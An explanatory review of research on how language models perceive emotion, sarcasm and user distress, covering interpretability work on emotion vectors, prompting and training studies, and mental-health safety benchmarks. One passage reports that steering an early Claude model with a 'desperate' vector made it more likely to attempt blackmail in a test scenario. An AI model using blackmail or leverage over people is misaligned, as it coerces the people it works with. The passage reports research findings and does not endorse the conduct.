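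Linking all the words in this way produces a tree. The trees were larger and deeper for the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters than for the model with 8 billion. The groups also resembled those in a well-known psychological classification, with specific kinds of sadness under sadness, for example. However, the trees come from the models' output probabilities, so they do not show what happens between input and output.

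A sensible tree also does not guarantee precise answers. When Llama 3.1 405B was given new stories that GPT-4o wrote about specific emotions, it chose the exact word out of 135 only 15.2% of the time. It chose a word from the correct one of six broad groups 87.1% of the time, compared with about 27% for always answering with a word for sadness. The correct answer was the emotion the researchers had told GPT-4o to write about, rather than an author's feeling or a reader's judgement.

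Okawa and colleagues also asked Llama to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. It was less accurate when answering as a woman, a Black person or a low-income person than as a man, a white person or a high-income person. When answering as an Asian person, it often labeled negative emotions as shame. When answering as a physically disabled person, it wrongly answered "frustration" for 26.5% of all emotions.

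To see whether real people differ in the same ways, the researchers asked 60 participants to choose among the six broad emotions for 135 of the stories. Black participants were more likely to interpret fear as anger, and women to interpret anger as fear. Llama showed the same tendencies when answering as a Black person or a woman, though less strongly.

This modestly supports the idea that Llama has learned real group differences. Only 16 participants were Black and two were Asian, too few to check the pattern for shame. Llama's accuracy by gender also did not match the participants'. A participant who saw anger in a "fear" story was disagreeing with GPT-4o's instructions, and may have read the story well. The experiment varied who was reading, so it does not show how Llama would interpret a message written by a Black or disabled user.

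### Emotion inside the model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked directly at the internal numbers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, where they work. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal numbers as it processed them. For each emotion, they calculated

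emotion vector = average over that emotion's stories − average over all emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text. This left a direction in the model's internal numbers for each emotion, such as "sad" or "angry", and researchers can measure how closely the numbers for any token align with it.

The vectors differed mainly along two dimensions, which correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81) and arousal (0.66) across 45 emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because a simpler analysis of emotion words might find the same structure. The vectors also responded to implied emotion. For instance, a message about a dog that had died that morning activated the "sad" vector without containing the word.

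Other researchers have found similar structures in smaller models, so emotion vectors are not unique to Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations with valence of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covers nine models and finds that adding emotion vectors changes what the models write, even in one with 124 million parameters.

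A strong "sad" reading does not necessarily mean that the model has recognised a sad user, as several of Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments show. In one, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became much more active in the later layers. The vector was tracking the danger of the situation, even though the user had expressed no terror and may have felt none.

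The reading also depends on which token researchers use. They compared readings from the last token of the user's message with readings from the token just before Claude's reply, using messages that called for a reply in a different tone. The correlation between the two sets of readings was only 0.11. The later readings predicted the emotional tone of the reply much better than the earlier ones (0.87 against 0.59). A researcher who measured only the later position could mistake the warmth of Claude's planned reply for the user's.

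Claude represents the emotions of the two speakers in a conversation separately to some extent, with one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the other person. The same vectors work for conversations between two invented characters, so they are not specific to users and assistants.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of each speaker's emotion in Claude's internal numbers and did not find a convincing one. A program trained on those numbers identified a character's hidden emotion in 76% of test dialogues, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the dialogues came with a description of the character's emotional state, and the program responded only weakly and haphazardly to ordinary documents. The 76% is therefore poor evidence that Claude could detect an emotion that someone hides, such as a colleague's panic behind a joke. Instead of keeping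 a lasting record, Claude may look back at earlier parts of a conversation whenever a speaker's emotion becomes relevant.

The researchers also changed Claude's behaviour by adding emotion vectors to its internal numbers. Adding more of the "desperate" vector, for example, made an early version of the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. This is strong evidence that the vectors affect what Claude does, which a correlation alone could not establish. The researchers stress that it doesn't show that Claude feels desperate. It also doesn't show that Claude reads desperation accurately in people.

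The choice of labels matters as much in studies of a model's internals as in tests of its answers. Claude's vectors come from stories in which it was told to portray particular emotions. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses small programs trained on Llama 3 70B's internal numbers, with labels from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that outside readers labelled. These programs learn to detect what those readers perceived, including any mistakes the readers shared.

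Sofroniew and colleagues did not compare their emotion vectors with users' own accounts of how they felt. Researchers could do this with short messages whose writers had separately recorded the emotion they felt and the one they meant to express. They would measure the vectors at the end of each message, then ask the model in a separate conversation what the writer felt. If the vector readings matched the writers' accounts better than the model's answers did, the model would be failing to use information it had. If the readings and answers both matched outside readers' judgments but not the writers' accounts, the messages probably lacked the necessary information, and changing how the model used its emotion vectors would not supply it.

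## What improves a model's reading

If a message does not show what its writer felt or meant, a model needs more evidence, such as the rest of the conversation or the writer's earlier posts, voice or answer to a question. Prompts and training can help a model use the evidence it has, but they cannot supply facts about a particular writer.

Some of these remedies seem mostly to make a model more likely to label text as sarcastic, which raises its score on a test full of sarcasm but makes it less accurate on ordinary messages.

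### The conversation so far

*CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Omni, a 2025 Alibaba model that accepts sound, on remarks from English television and Mandarin conversations. The model received the audio of each remark first alone, then with the preceding dialogue as text. The study measured AUROC, which is how often the model gives a randomly chosen sarcastic remark a higher sarcasm score than a randomly chosen sincere one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the measure does not depend on the score above which a remark counts as sarcastic.

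Including the earlier dialogue raised the AUROC from 0.734 to 0.774 in Mandarin but only from 0.775 to 0.780 in English. Sun and colleagues also distorted the remarks, making the words hard to make out and flattening the melody. With the dialogue, the model still scored 0.67 in Mandarin, so the earlier lines helped somewhat to predict sarcasm almost regardless of what the person said next. In English it scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

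More context can also make a model's reading worse. *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) collected 214 statements from German satirical television shows and tested models with and without up to 15 seconds of surrounding material. When Qwen3-8B read transcripts, adding this material lowered its average F1 score (the mean of its scores for sarcastic and sincere statements) from 83.3% to 45.6%, below the about 52% that guessing would give.

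The prompt identified the statement to judge, but Scott and colleagues suspect that the models judged the wrong part of the extract. That seems plausible, because a model that ignored the extra material would have kept its original score, and on a satirical show the sentence before a sincere statement is quite likely to be mocking. A developer who adds context therefore needs to check that the model still judges the right message.

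### The writer's past posts

Oprea and Magdy's 2019 programs used an author's earlier tweets to predict whether the author would use a sarcasm hashtag, but they were much worse at predicting whether readers would see sarcasm. A likely reason is that an author's habits affect what the author intends, while strangers who label a single tweet usually don't know those habits. In terms of Bayes' rule, the earlier tweets provide a prior probability that a new tweet is sarcastic.

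Oprea and Magdy also added the history to a program that did read the tweet. Its F1 score rose from 0.863 to 0.934 on tweets labelled by hashtag, and from 0.711 to 0.739 on tweets labelled by readers. The reader-labelled test set had only 62 tweets, so one or two answers could account for the second difference. No user's tweets appeared in both the training and test sets, so the programs must have learned what a sarcastic person's history tends to look like rather than memorised which users were sarcastic.

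*A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (2026) applies the same idea to Chinese comments. One part of the program processes the comment, another turns the user's past behaviour into a list of numbers, and a third combines the two.

These are small programs built for one task. A general model could instead read months of a writer's messages directly, though the German results suggest that extra text may distract it. A good test would give the model either the writer's history or an equally long one from somebody else. If the model uses what it learns about the writer, only the writer's own history should help.

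### Prompts that look for a contradiction

In *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present SarcasmCue, a set of four methods for detecting sarcasm. The simplest, chain of contradiction, has three steps. Applied to "Great, another meeting", it might go like this:

1. The model identifies the surface sentiment. "Great" is positive.
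2. It works out what the writer really means from style, punctuation and common sense. "Another" suggests that there have been too many meetings, so the writer is probably annoyed.
3. It compares the two. They don't match, so it answers "sarcastic".

The table shows F1 scores averaged over four collections of tweets, forum debates and television dialogue. All four models date from 2024, so the results are out of date.

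| | Plain question | General step-by-step reasoning | Chain of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 55.7% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 43.2% | 42.1% | 41.3% |

GPT-4o and Claude, the two stronger models, improved a little overall, while the small models didn't improve. Most of the improvement came from the tweets, where GPT-4o and Claude each gained about seven points. On one set of forum debates, Claude lost more than three points.

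The other methods use ten kinds of cue, such as keywords, punctuation, topic and emotional words. In the graph of cues method, the model examines one cue at a time until it rates its own confidence at 95% or higher. This raised GPT-4o's score on the tweets by 11 points but lowered it on a set of forum debates by about the same amount. Bagging of cues takes a vote among answers based on random subsets of the cues. It raised Llama's score by 15 points and slightly lowered GPT-4o's and Claude's. Tensor of cues gave the small models their best scores, but it trains extra layers on labelled examples, so comparing it with asking a plain question is unfair.

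The three methods that need no training produced more false alarms than misses. Yao and colleagues found that these methods were too sensitive to negative information, exaggeration and rhetorical devices. The third step of chain of contradiction probably encourages this, since under its instructions a mismatch makes a sentence "probably" sarcastic. That step would also flag Amy's lie to the director in the opera story as probable sarcasm, because her words differ from what she believes.

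### Prompts that state what is implied

Pragmatic metacognitive prompting asks a model to interpret a remark and then review its own interpretation. In *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2025) do this with two separate requests. In the first, the model summarises the conversation, states what the speaker implies and thinks, and decides whether the speaker is pretending. In the second, it receives that analysis and checks six points, including what the remark takes for granted and what the speaker hopes to achieve, before answering.

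| Accuracy | Tweets: plain | Tweets: two-stage | Television: plain | Television: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 86.7% | 67.2% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.1% | 81.5% | 74.8% | 72.6% |

Differences in model version, test items or scoring could explain part of GPT-4o's large gains, because Lee and colleagues took the scores for the plain question from Yao and colleagues instead of running it themselves. The published figures also contain errors. Two rows of scores for Claude repeat those of Llama 3 8B.

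For both Llama models on the television dialogue, the average F1 score is higher than the accuracy, which is impossible if both are calculated from the same yes-or-no answers. If *x* is the number of items of one class that a model gets right and *E* is its total number of mistakes, the F1 score for that class is 2*x* / (2*x* + *E*). The average of the two classes' F1 scores is highest when *x* is the same for both, and that maximum equals the accuracy.

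*Nek Minit* (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025) adapted the method for Australian and Indian English, using 150 sarcastic texts for each and 150 American ones for comparison. It tested Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 Google model, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

| Sarcastic texts recognised | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, plain question | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemma, told the country of origin | not tested | 72% | 61% |
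| Gemma, pragmatic prompt | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama, plain question | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| Llama, pragmatic prompt | 90% | 92% | 79% |

Every text was sarcastic, so a program that always answered "sarcastic" would score 100%. The pragmatic prompt also pushes the model towards that answer, because its third step asks for an initial explanation of why the text is sarcastic before the model has finished deciding whether it is. Without sincere texts, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from better understanding.

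A model can correctly label a comment as sarcastic but misinterpret the joke. Gemma did this with an Australian's comment, "Whitlam wanted to shut it down did he not? Nek Minit". It identified Gough Whitlam as a former prime minister and "nek minit" as slang for "very soon", and interpreted the question as one the writer was only pretending to ask. After a review of that analysis, its final interpretation was that the writer was dismissing the issue as trivial. According to the Australian annotator, the writer was making fun of how Whitlam lost office before he could do anything.

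Singh and colleagues measured explanations separately. GPT-4o scored each one from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the annotator's. The pragmatic prompt raised Gemma's average from 2.9 to 4.0 for Australian texts and from 2.6 to 3.8 for Indian ones. These scores are better evidence of improved understanding than the hit rates, but the two measures are not independent, because a text the model missed had no explanation that could score well.

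### Training on examples

In *Small Wins Big* (2026), Majumder and Sen compared how well a small trained model and four larger open models detect sarcasm in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They trained DistilBERT, a model from 2019, on 18,760 English headlines and then on 2,342 Hinglish ones. On 2,344 new Hinglish headlines, half of them sarcastic, it was right 83.9% of the time. The best of the larger models, Llama 3.1 with a few examples in its prompt, was right 62.3% of the time. Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi 4 did worse.

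Most of the improvement came from the Hinglish examples. DistilBERT scored 56.9% with only its original English training and 64.5% after further training on English headlines. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the Hinglish examples by translating English headlines, so a developer could apply the method to other mixed languages fairly cheaply. Two people checked a sample of the translations and found 15% unsatisfactory.

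However, the test may have measured a narrower skill than recognizing sarcasm. The sarcastic headlines came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and the others from *HuffPost*. DistilBERT could learn each publication's typical style and subjects, while the larger models had to judge from a general idea of sarcasm. "Child on first day at refugee camp misses dead parents" counts as sarcastic because *The Onion* printed it, but a reader who didn't know that could reasonably take it as sad news, and DistilBERT also got it wrong.

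Some of the larger models did poorly without examples. Llama 3.1 had an accuracy of 49.5% and an F1 score of 0.34, almost exactly what a program would get by giving the same answer every time.

Majumder and Sen tested no flagship model, so their result does not show that small models beat the strongest ones. A flagship might do well partly by recognising old *Onion* headlines from its training text, so a fair comparison would need new headlines. They also did not train the four larger models on the same examples, but they name this as a next step.

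Larger models can also benefit from such training. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, trained several models on clips from English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. The average F1 score of Qwen2.5-Omni, which received text, sound and video, rose from 62.2% to 70.1% on the sitcoms and from 56.3% to 80.3% on the stand-up. That of Llama 3 8B, which received only text, rose from 51.2% to 58.3% on the sitcoms and from 48.5% to 70.9% on the stand-up. DistilBERT's lead may therefore reflect its training more than its small size.

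In both studies, the test items came from the same sources as the training items. A trained detector can do badly on text from other sources, like the neural network that did well on hashtagged tweets but poorly on tweets labelled by their authors. A company that wants to detect sarcasm in customer complaints would have to train and test a detector on complaints.

### Adding the voice

Sound restores the prosody that writing removes, so adding it might improve a model's reading. The table compares average F1 scores for the same clips presented as transcripts, as sound and as both. The German results come from Scott and colleagues and the others from Li and colleagues.

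| | Transcript | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, German television | 81.7% | 67.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, German television | 62.1% | 66.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, English sitcoms | 53.9% | 58.6% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Chinese stand-up | 58.4% | 56.3% | 54.8% |

Gemini did much worse with sound alone than with a transcript, even though the recordings contain the words as well as the voice. On the 155 German clips whose labels were unanimous, people scored about the same either way, with 86.1% from transcripts and 87.9% from sound. The best model scores on those clips were 87.8% from transcripts, by Qwen3-8B, and 66.8% from sound, by Gemini.

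Li and colleagues counted which answers changed when Qwen2.5-Omni received sound in addition to the transcript. On the Chinese clips, the model caught 34 sarcastic remarks it had previously missed, but it also called 43 sincere remarks sarcastic that it had previously judged correctly. No answer changed from sarcastic to sincere. Based on the published counts, the share of sarcastic remarks it caught rose from 61% to 80%, and the share of sincere remarks it called sarcastic rose from 44% to 64%. Its ability to tell the two apart (d′) therefore barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.47, and the sound mostly made it more likely to answer "sarcastic". The results were better on the 181 English clips, where adding sound corrected 24 mistakes and introduced 13.

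In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the sincere remarks Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni mistook for sarcasm had higher pitch and more frequent or irregular pauses than the sincere remarks they got right. Chen and colleagues call this a stereotype of expressive speech. In their English sitcoms, however, sarcastic speech was on average lower in pitch than sincere speech, with louder peaks. In their Chinese stand-up clips, it had longer pauses in total and more rises and falls in pitch.

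In one clip, a speaker sincerely says, "You had no relationship!!" Qwen3-Omni described the delivery as playful and exaggerated, cited a contradiction with the serious words, and classified the line as sarcastic.

To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues took other sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised their pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. In English, the models then called 34% to 61% of the clips sarcastic, depending on the model and the type of input. Qwen3-Omni had the highest rate, when it received a transcript plus audio filtered to remove the words but keep the melody and rhythm. In Chinese, the range was 19% to 41%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was an exception, changing its answer on only 5% to 17% of clips.

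This is good evidence that pitch and pauses influence the models, but the rates should be treated with some caution. Chen and colleagues used software to check that the altered speech was still intelligible, but this doesn't show whether people would still hear it as sincere. Some answers may also have changed because of the processing itself, or because a model's answers for that clip already varied. Putting the clips through the same processing without altering the pitch or pauses would give a baseline.

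Their summary that sound does not help models detect more sarcasm is also too strong. When Qwen3-Omni received full sound with the English transcripts, false alarms rose by 9.8% of all clips, but missed sarcasm fell by 7.5%. In Chinese, misses fell slightly more (9.7%) than false alarms rose (8.6%).

Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni relies mainly on the words to detect sarcasm. When a synthetic voice read the transcripts neutrally, the AUROC fell only from 0.734 to 0.695 in Mandarin and from 0.775 to 0.687 in English. When the original melody remained but the words were hard to make out, it fell to 0.549 in Mandarin and 0.370 in English. Compared with a version that had neither clear words nor melody, the melody raised the model's sarcasm score for most clips, but almost as much for sincere remarks as for sarcastic ones.

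The voice contains some useful information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection*, trained small programs on the English sitcom clips. The programs scored 69.1% from text, 67.5% from sound and 70.8% from both, so most of the useful information in the voice was also in the words. GPT-4o, an older general model, scored 67.5% from the transcripts without that training. A developer using Qwen2.5-Omni might gain more by switching to a model that reads text better than by adding sound.

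### Tone tags and questions

A writer can remove the need to guess by adding a tone tag, such as "/s" for sarcasm. The tag is an author label inside the message, and a model only has to know the convention. Untagged messages remain a problem, because most people do not tag all their sarcasm. If a writer tags a share *t* of their sarcastic messages and never tags sincere ones, then

odds of sarcasm without a tag = (1 − *t*) × odds before

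A missing sarcasm tag is weak evidence that a message is sincere unless the writer uses tags consistently. Suppose half of a writer's messages are sarcastic. If the writer tags 20% of the sarcastic ones, an untagged message still has a 44% chance of being sarcastic. If the writer tags 95% of them, the chance falls to about 5%.

Researchers can also let a model request missing context. Singh and colleagues let Gemma answer "need_context" when it could not explain the sarcasm in a text, and they also tested a version that could search the web. For the comment "This case seriously is now sounding like a badly written Crime Patrol episode", that version looked up *Crime Patrol* and found that it was an Indian crime series. Each group had 150 texts, and the table shows what happened to those whose sarcasm Gemma failed to explain.

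| | Called sincere | Asked for context |
|---|---|---|
| Australian, plain question | 36 | 9 |
| Australian, with search | 36 | 1 |
| Indian, plain question | 18 | 43 |
| Indian, with search | 18 | 4 |

Searching removed most of Gemma's requests for context but did not change how many sarcastic texts it mistook for sincere. The requests came when a text contained an unfamiliar reference, as many of the Indian texts did. Sarcastic texts that made sense when read literally did not prompt requests, and mistaking these for sincere was the more common failure with the Australian texts.

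The test also counted "need_context" as a wrong answer, although it may be the best answer to an unclear message. Training a model to do well on such tests would teach it to guess when a message is unclear. Models may seldom respond with a clarifying question unless the prompt offers that option, and they hardly ever did in the study of emoticons mistaken for code.

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a message is sarcastic, *M* the cost of missing sarcasm, *F* the cost of treating a sincere message as sarcastic and *Q* the cost of interrupting the writer. If the writer's answer would settle the matter, the model should ask when

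*Q* < the smaller of *p* × *M* and (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose a model drafting a reply to "Great, another meeting" gives sarcasm a probability of 70%. A wrong guess either way would cause 10 units of embarrassment, and asking a question would be as bad as 1 unit. Replying on its best guess would cause 3 units on average, so the model should ask. At 98%, the average falls to 0.2, and the model should reply without asking.

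The rule works only if the probabilities are realistic. If Gemma gave sarcasm a 40% chance in the 36 Australian texts it called sincere, a developer could change the instructions so that it asks about them. At 1%, the rule would almost never prompt a question, and the model would first have to learn how Australians joke.

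## Conversations with people in distress

A student who writes to a chatbot, "failed the resit too lol 🙂 can you fix my CV" may have shrugged off the failure, or may have cried about it an hour ago and added the smiley so that nobody would make a fuss. Flat wording can hide a feeling just as well, as in "It's fine. I'll just stay in this weekend."

A chatbot may miss sincere distress, or take it for a joke, and respond only to the practical request, such as help with a CV. It may also take a joke for a crisis and answer "if this meeting runs over I will actually die 💀" with the number of a suicide helpline.

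### What each mistake costs

Someone who hints at a feeling may be testing whether it is safe to say more. If the chatbot jokes back, they may not try again, and in the worst case nobody finds out how bad things are. A false alarm usually does much less harm, but it can affect far more people. The user with the long meeting may feel patronised, stop talking frankly to the chatbot, or get used to ignoring the helpline number.

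A model that is quick to see irony might mistakenly dismiss "I can't do this any more 😂" as a joke, but it might also be right to doubt a cheerful "I'm great 🙂".

Older chatbots both underestimated and overestimated suicide risk. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study by Lauderdale and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated veterans' suicide risk lower than mental health professionals did in the most acute cases and higher in the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* mentions other research in which chatbots sometimes showed crisis resources in lower-risk situations but missed more obvious cases of high risk.

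Changing the threshold for raising an alarm would not fix this, since it would only trade one kind of mistake for the other.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a good judge can be wrong most of the time when it reports something rare. If a share *b* of messages is ironic, and the judge has a hit rate *H* and a false-alarm rate *F*, then

share of "ironic" verdicts that are right = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

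Suppose 5% of messages are ironic. The table uses the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro (99% and 67%) and for people (87% and 38%) from the experiment with the opera stories.

| Out of 1,000 messages | Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates | People's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic messages called ironic (of 50) | 50 | 44 |
| Sincere messages called ironic (of 950) | 637 | 361 |
| Share of "ironic" verdicts that are right | 7% | 11% |

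Guo and colleagues built many of those stories to be borderline, so the rates in real chats will differ, and false-alarm rates there are probably much lower. But even a judge that caught every ironic message would need a false-alarm rate of about 5% or less for at least half of the messages it flagged to be ironic.

The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for crises. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested three filters on 1,800 messages written by language models. Half of the messages described a crisis such as suicidal thoughts, abuse or psychosis. They then calculated how often each filter's alarms would be right if only 2% of messages described a crisis.

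That may be far too high for a general chatbot. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The last column applies the formula to that figure. The filters also look for other crises, so the share of crisis messages would be somewhat higher than 0.05%.

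| Filter | Crises found | Harmless messages flagged | Alarms right at 2% | Alarms right at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 72% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.9% | 0.1% | 90% | 17% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 75.9% | 24.4% | 6% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's filter missed more than half of the crises, although it looks best in the last column. Its 17% depends on a single false alarm among 900 harmless messages, so the true figure could be as low as 3% or much higher. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Verily, which makes the filter with the best overall results.

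The harmless messages were also easy to recognise, since they were about things like appointments, insurance and diet. Nelson and colleagues repeated the test on 794 messages from another collection, in which the harmless messages were also related to mental health. The Verily filter still found 98% of the crises, but it flagged 14% of the harmless messages, up from 0.8% in the first test. If 2% of messages were crises, only about 12% of the messages it flagged would be crises.

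Jokes about dying could be even harder. *Copewell* (2026), which describes a mental wellness system, reports that the system scored 68% on frustrated exaggeration and tended to treat it as a crisis. The paper also claims that every alarm in its tests was appropriate, which contradicts that score. The test included only 30 crisis scenarios, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

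### Hints and coded language

*TherapyProbe* (2026) describes chatbots that recognise "I want to kill myself" but miss "I wonder if anyone would notice if I disappeared". They may also miss euphemisms such as "I'm ready to go home". Researchers found these patterns by simulating conversations, and the paper gives no error rate for them.

In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 1,308 machine-written messages that implied suicidal thoughts without stating them. GPT-4 judged between 36% and 86% of the replies suitable, depending on the model. A suitable reply had to encourage the person to seek support and go beyond general reassurance, so a reply could fail even if the model had recognised the danger.

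The researchers also told the models that the person had been expressing concerns about purpose and belonging. They conclude that this warning helped. It reduced the rate of harmful replies for seven of the eight models, but the share of suitable replies fell for six of them, including DeepSeek R1, whose share dropped from 61% to 34%.

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by having GPT-5.6 Terra play teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 basic scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. In some, the teenager says plainly what is wrong, while in others they hint at it or deny it when asked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the chatbots' replies.

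Chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases (225 of 435). Telling them that the user was a teenager and that safety came first did not change that figure, although it reduced failures to discourage emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. Evidently, an instruction to be careful can more easily stop a chatbot from acting like a best friend than help it notice indirect signs of suicide risk.

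A chatbot counted as failing a scenario if it failed any version of it, and scenarios had about nine versions on average, so the 52% is not the chance that a chatbot will miss a given hint. If all nine versions tested the same skill and failures were independent, a failure rate of 8% per conversation would produce the 52%. Failures on the same scenario are unlikely to be independent, so the rate per conversation is probably between 8% and 52%.

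Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some chatbots wrote before replying. When a teenager's opening message contained a warning sign, the reasoning treated it as a safety concern in 69% of cases, mentioned it without connecting it to any risk in 30%, and left it out in 1%. In that 30%, the model had in some sense picked up the detail but had not inferred what it might mean. Written reasoning can omit things that influenced the reply, so these percentages are approximate.

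To understand coded language, a model also has to know the vocabulary. For *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), mental health workers in Singapore listed expressions that young people use, such as "sewer slide" for suicide and "barcode" for scars from self-harm. The resulting benchmark has 10,003 messages, many adapted from local forums. It also includes harmless exaggeration, such as "Work is killing me today".

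The researchers tested five models from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, GPT 5.6 Terra and Grok 4.3) on 2,001 of these messages. The models gave emotional support 90.5% to 99.9% of the time when a message called for it, but asked a clarifying question only 60.0% to 82.5% of the time when one was needed.

Automated stand-ins for six practitioners decided what kind of reply each message needed, and other models judged whether the replies provided it, so these rates are rough. A model that doesn't understand a message can also offer support more easily than it can ask a useful question, because "That sounds really hard" suits almost any bad day, while a useful question has to identify what is unclear.

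The tests by Mock and Tan concern hints and slang more than jokes. Nelson's study comes closer to the student's smiley, since 16% of its crisis messages contained emoji or similar symbols, but its main results do not report those messages separately.

### Noticing distress and acting on it

Other tests suggest that models usually notice distress but often respond to it incompletely. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's side of each conversation and the criteria for a good reply. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, the best met 93.3%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%.

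Yet in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it left out at least one helpful action that the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations, and 94.5% still offered some route to human help.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. DistressBench includes explicit statements as well as hints, and scores each conversation separately. Mock's results are also consistent with chatbots having trouble acting on a risk even after they recognise it. When a chatbot's reasoning identified a risk but did not plan everything the situation called for, 58% of replies failed, hardly better than the 66% when it missed the risk. When it identified the risk and planned every step, 14% failed. Some of that difference may be because the risks that models recognise are easier to deal with.

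Sometimes a model detected the risk but did not pursue it, usually because the teenager had already refused help. A friend might do the same out of respect, but it generally counted as a failure under the researchers' criteria.

A warm reply can also miss a warning sign. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated elderly widow who said she sometimes wished God would take her. When she added that she was not afraid of dying, Grok 4.3 told her that this was okay. The study classed the risk in that conversation as recognised, but Grok responded to her words as acceptance of death rather than as a warning sign.

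Safety filters can react more to an agitated tone than to danger. In DistressBench, one model returned no reply in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

Asking a question would often be the best response to an unclear message, but models differ greatly in how well they do it. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, some of them in several configurations, on 200 simulated patients, including 40 who were not at risk. Scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring risk, which means finding out more about the person's situation, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1.

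A model should ask a question when it expects asking to do less harm than guessing. Suppose missing real distress does 100 units of harm, treating a joke as a crisis does 5, and asking a light question such as "How are you feeling about it?" does 1. The model should then ask whenever it puts the probability of distress between 1% and 80%. Above 80%, it should respond to the distress directly.

If 0.05% of messages come from people in serious distress, a message has to be about 20 times as common among them as among other users for there to be a 1% chance that its sender is in serious distress. A smiley after bad news is unlikely to be that distinctive by itself, but it might be when combined with remarks about not sleeping and having nobody to tell.

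### How far clinicians agree

These tests treat clinicians' judgements as correct, but clinicians often disagree. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating of suicide severity only 65.7% of the time, although they agreed on 84.5% of the items about identifying risk. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed least about whether a reply had recognised the distress, partly because they differed on whether a reply had to name it.

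Tan and colleagues asked three peer supporters and three clinicians to label the same 30 messages. They measured agreement between two people by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number either had used, so identical answers score 1. Agreement averaged 0.51 among the peer supporters and 0.55 among the clinicians.

The choice of expert can greatly change a model's score. The share of GPT 5.6 Terra's replies that met every requirement ranged from 37.0% to 77.7%, depending on which clinician the automated judge imitated. Some clinicians expect more from a reply, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model misread the message.

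### What OpenAI reports about ChatGPT

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on the version of GPT-5 that it described in October 2025. One aim was to make the model more attentive to indirect signs of suicide risk. In 630 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across the topics tested, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. On OpenAI's automated test of similar conversations, 91% of the new model's replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

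The company chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these are not error rates for everyday use. It also wrote the standards itself, though it consulted outside experts.

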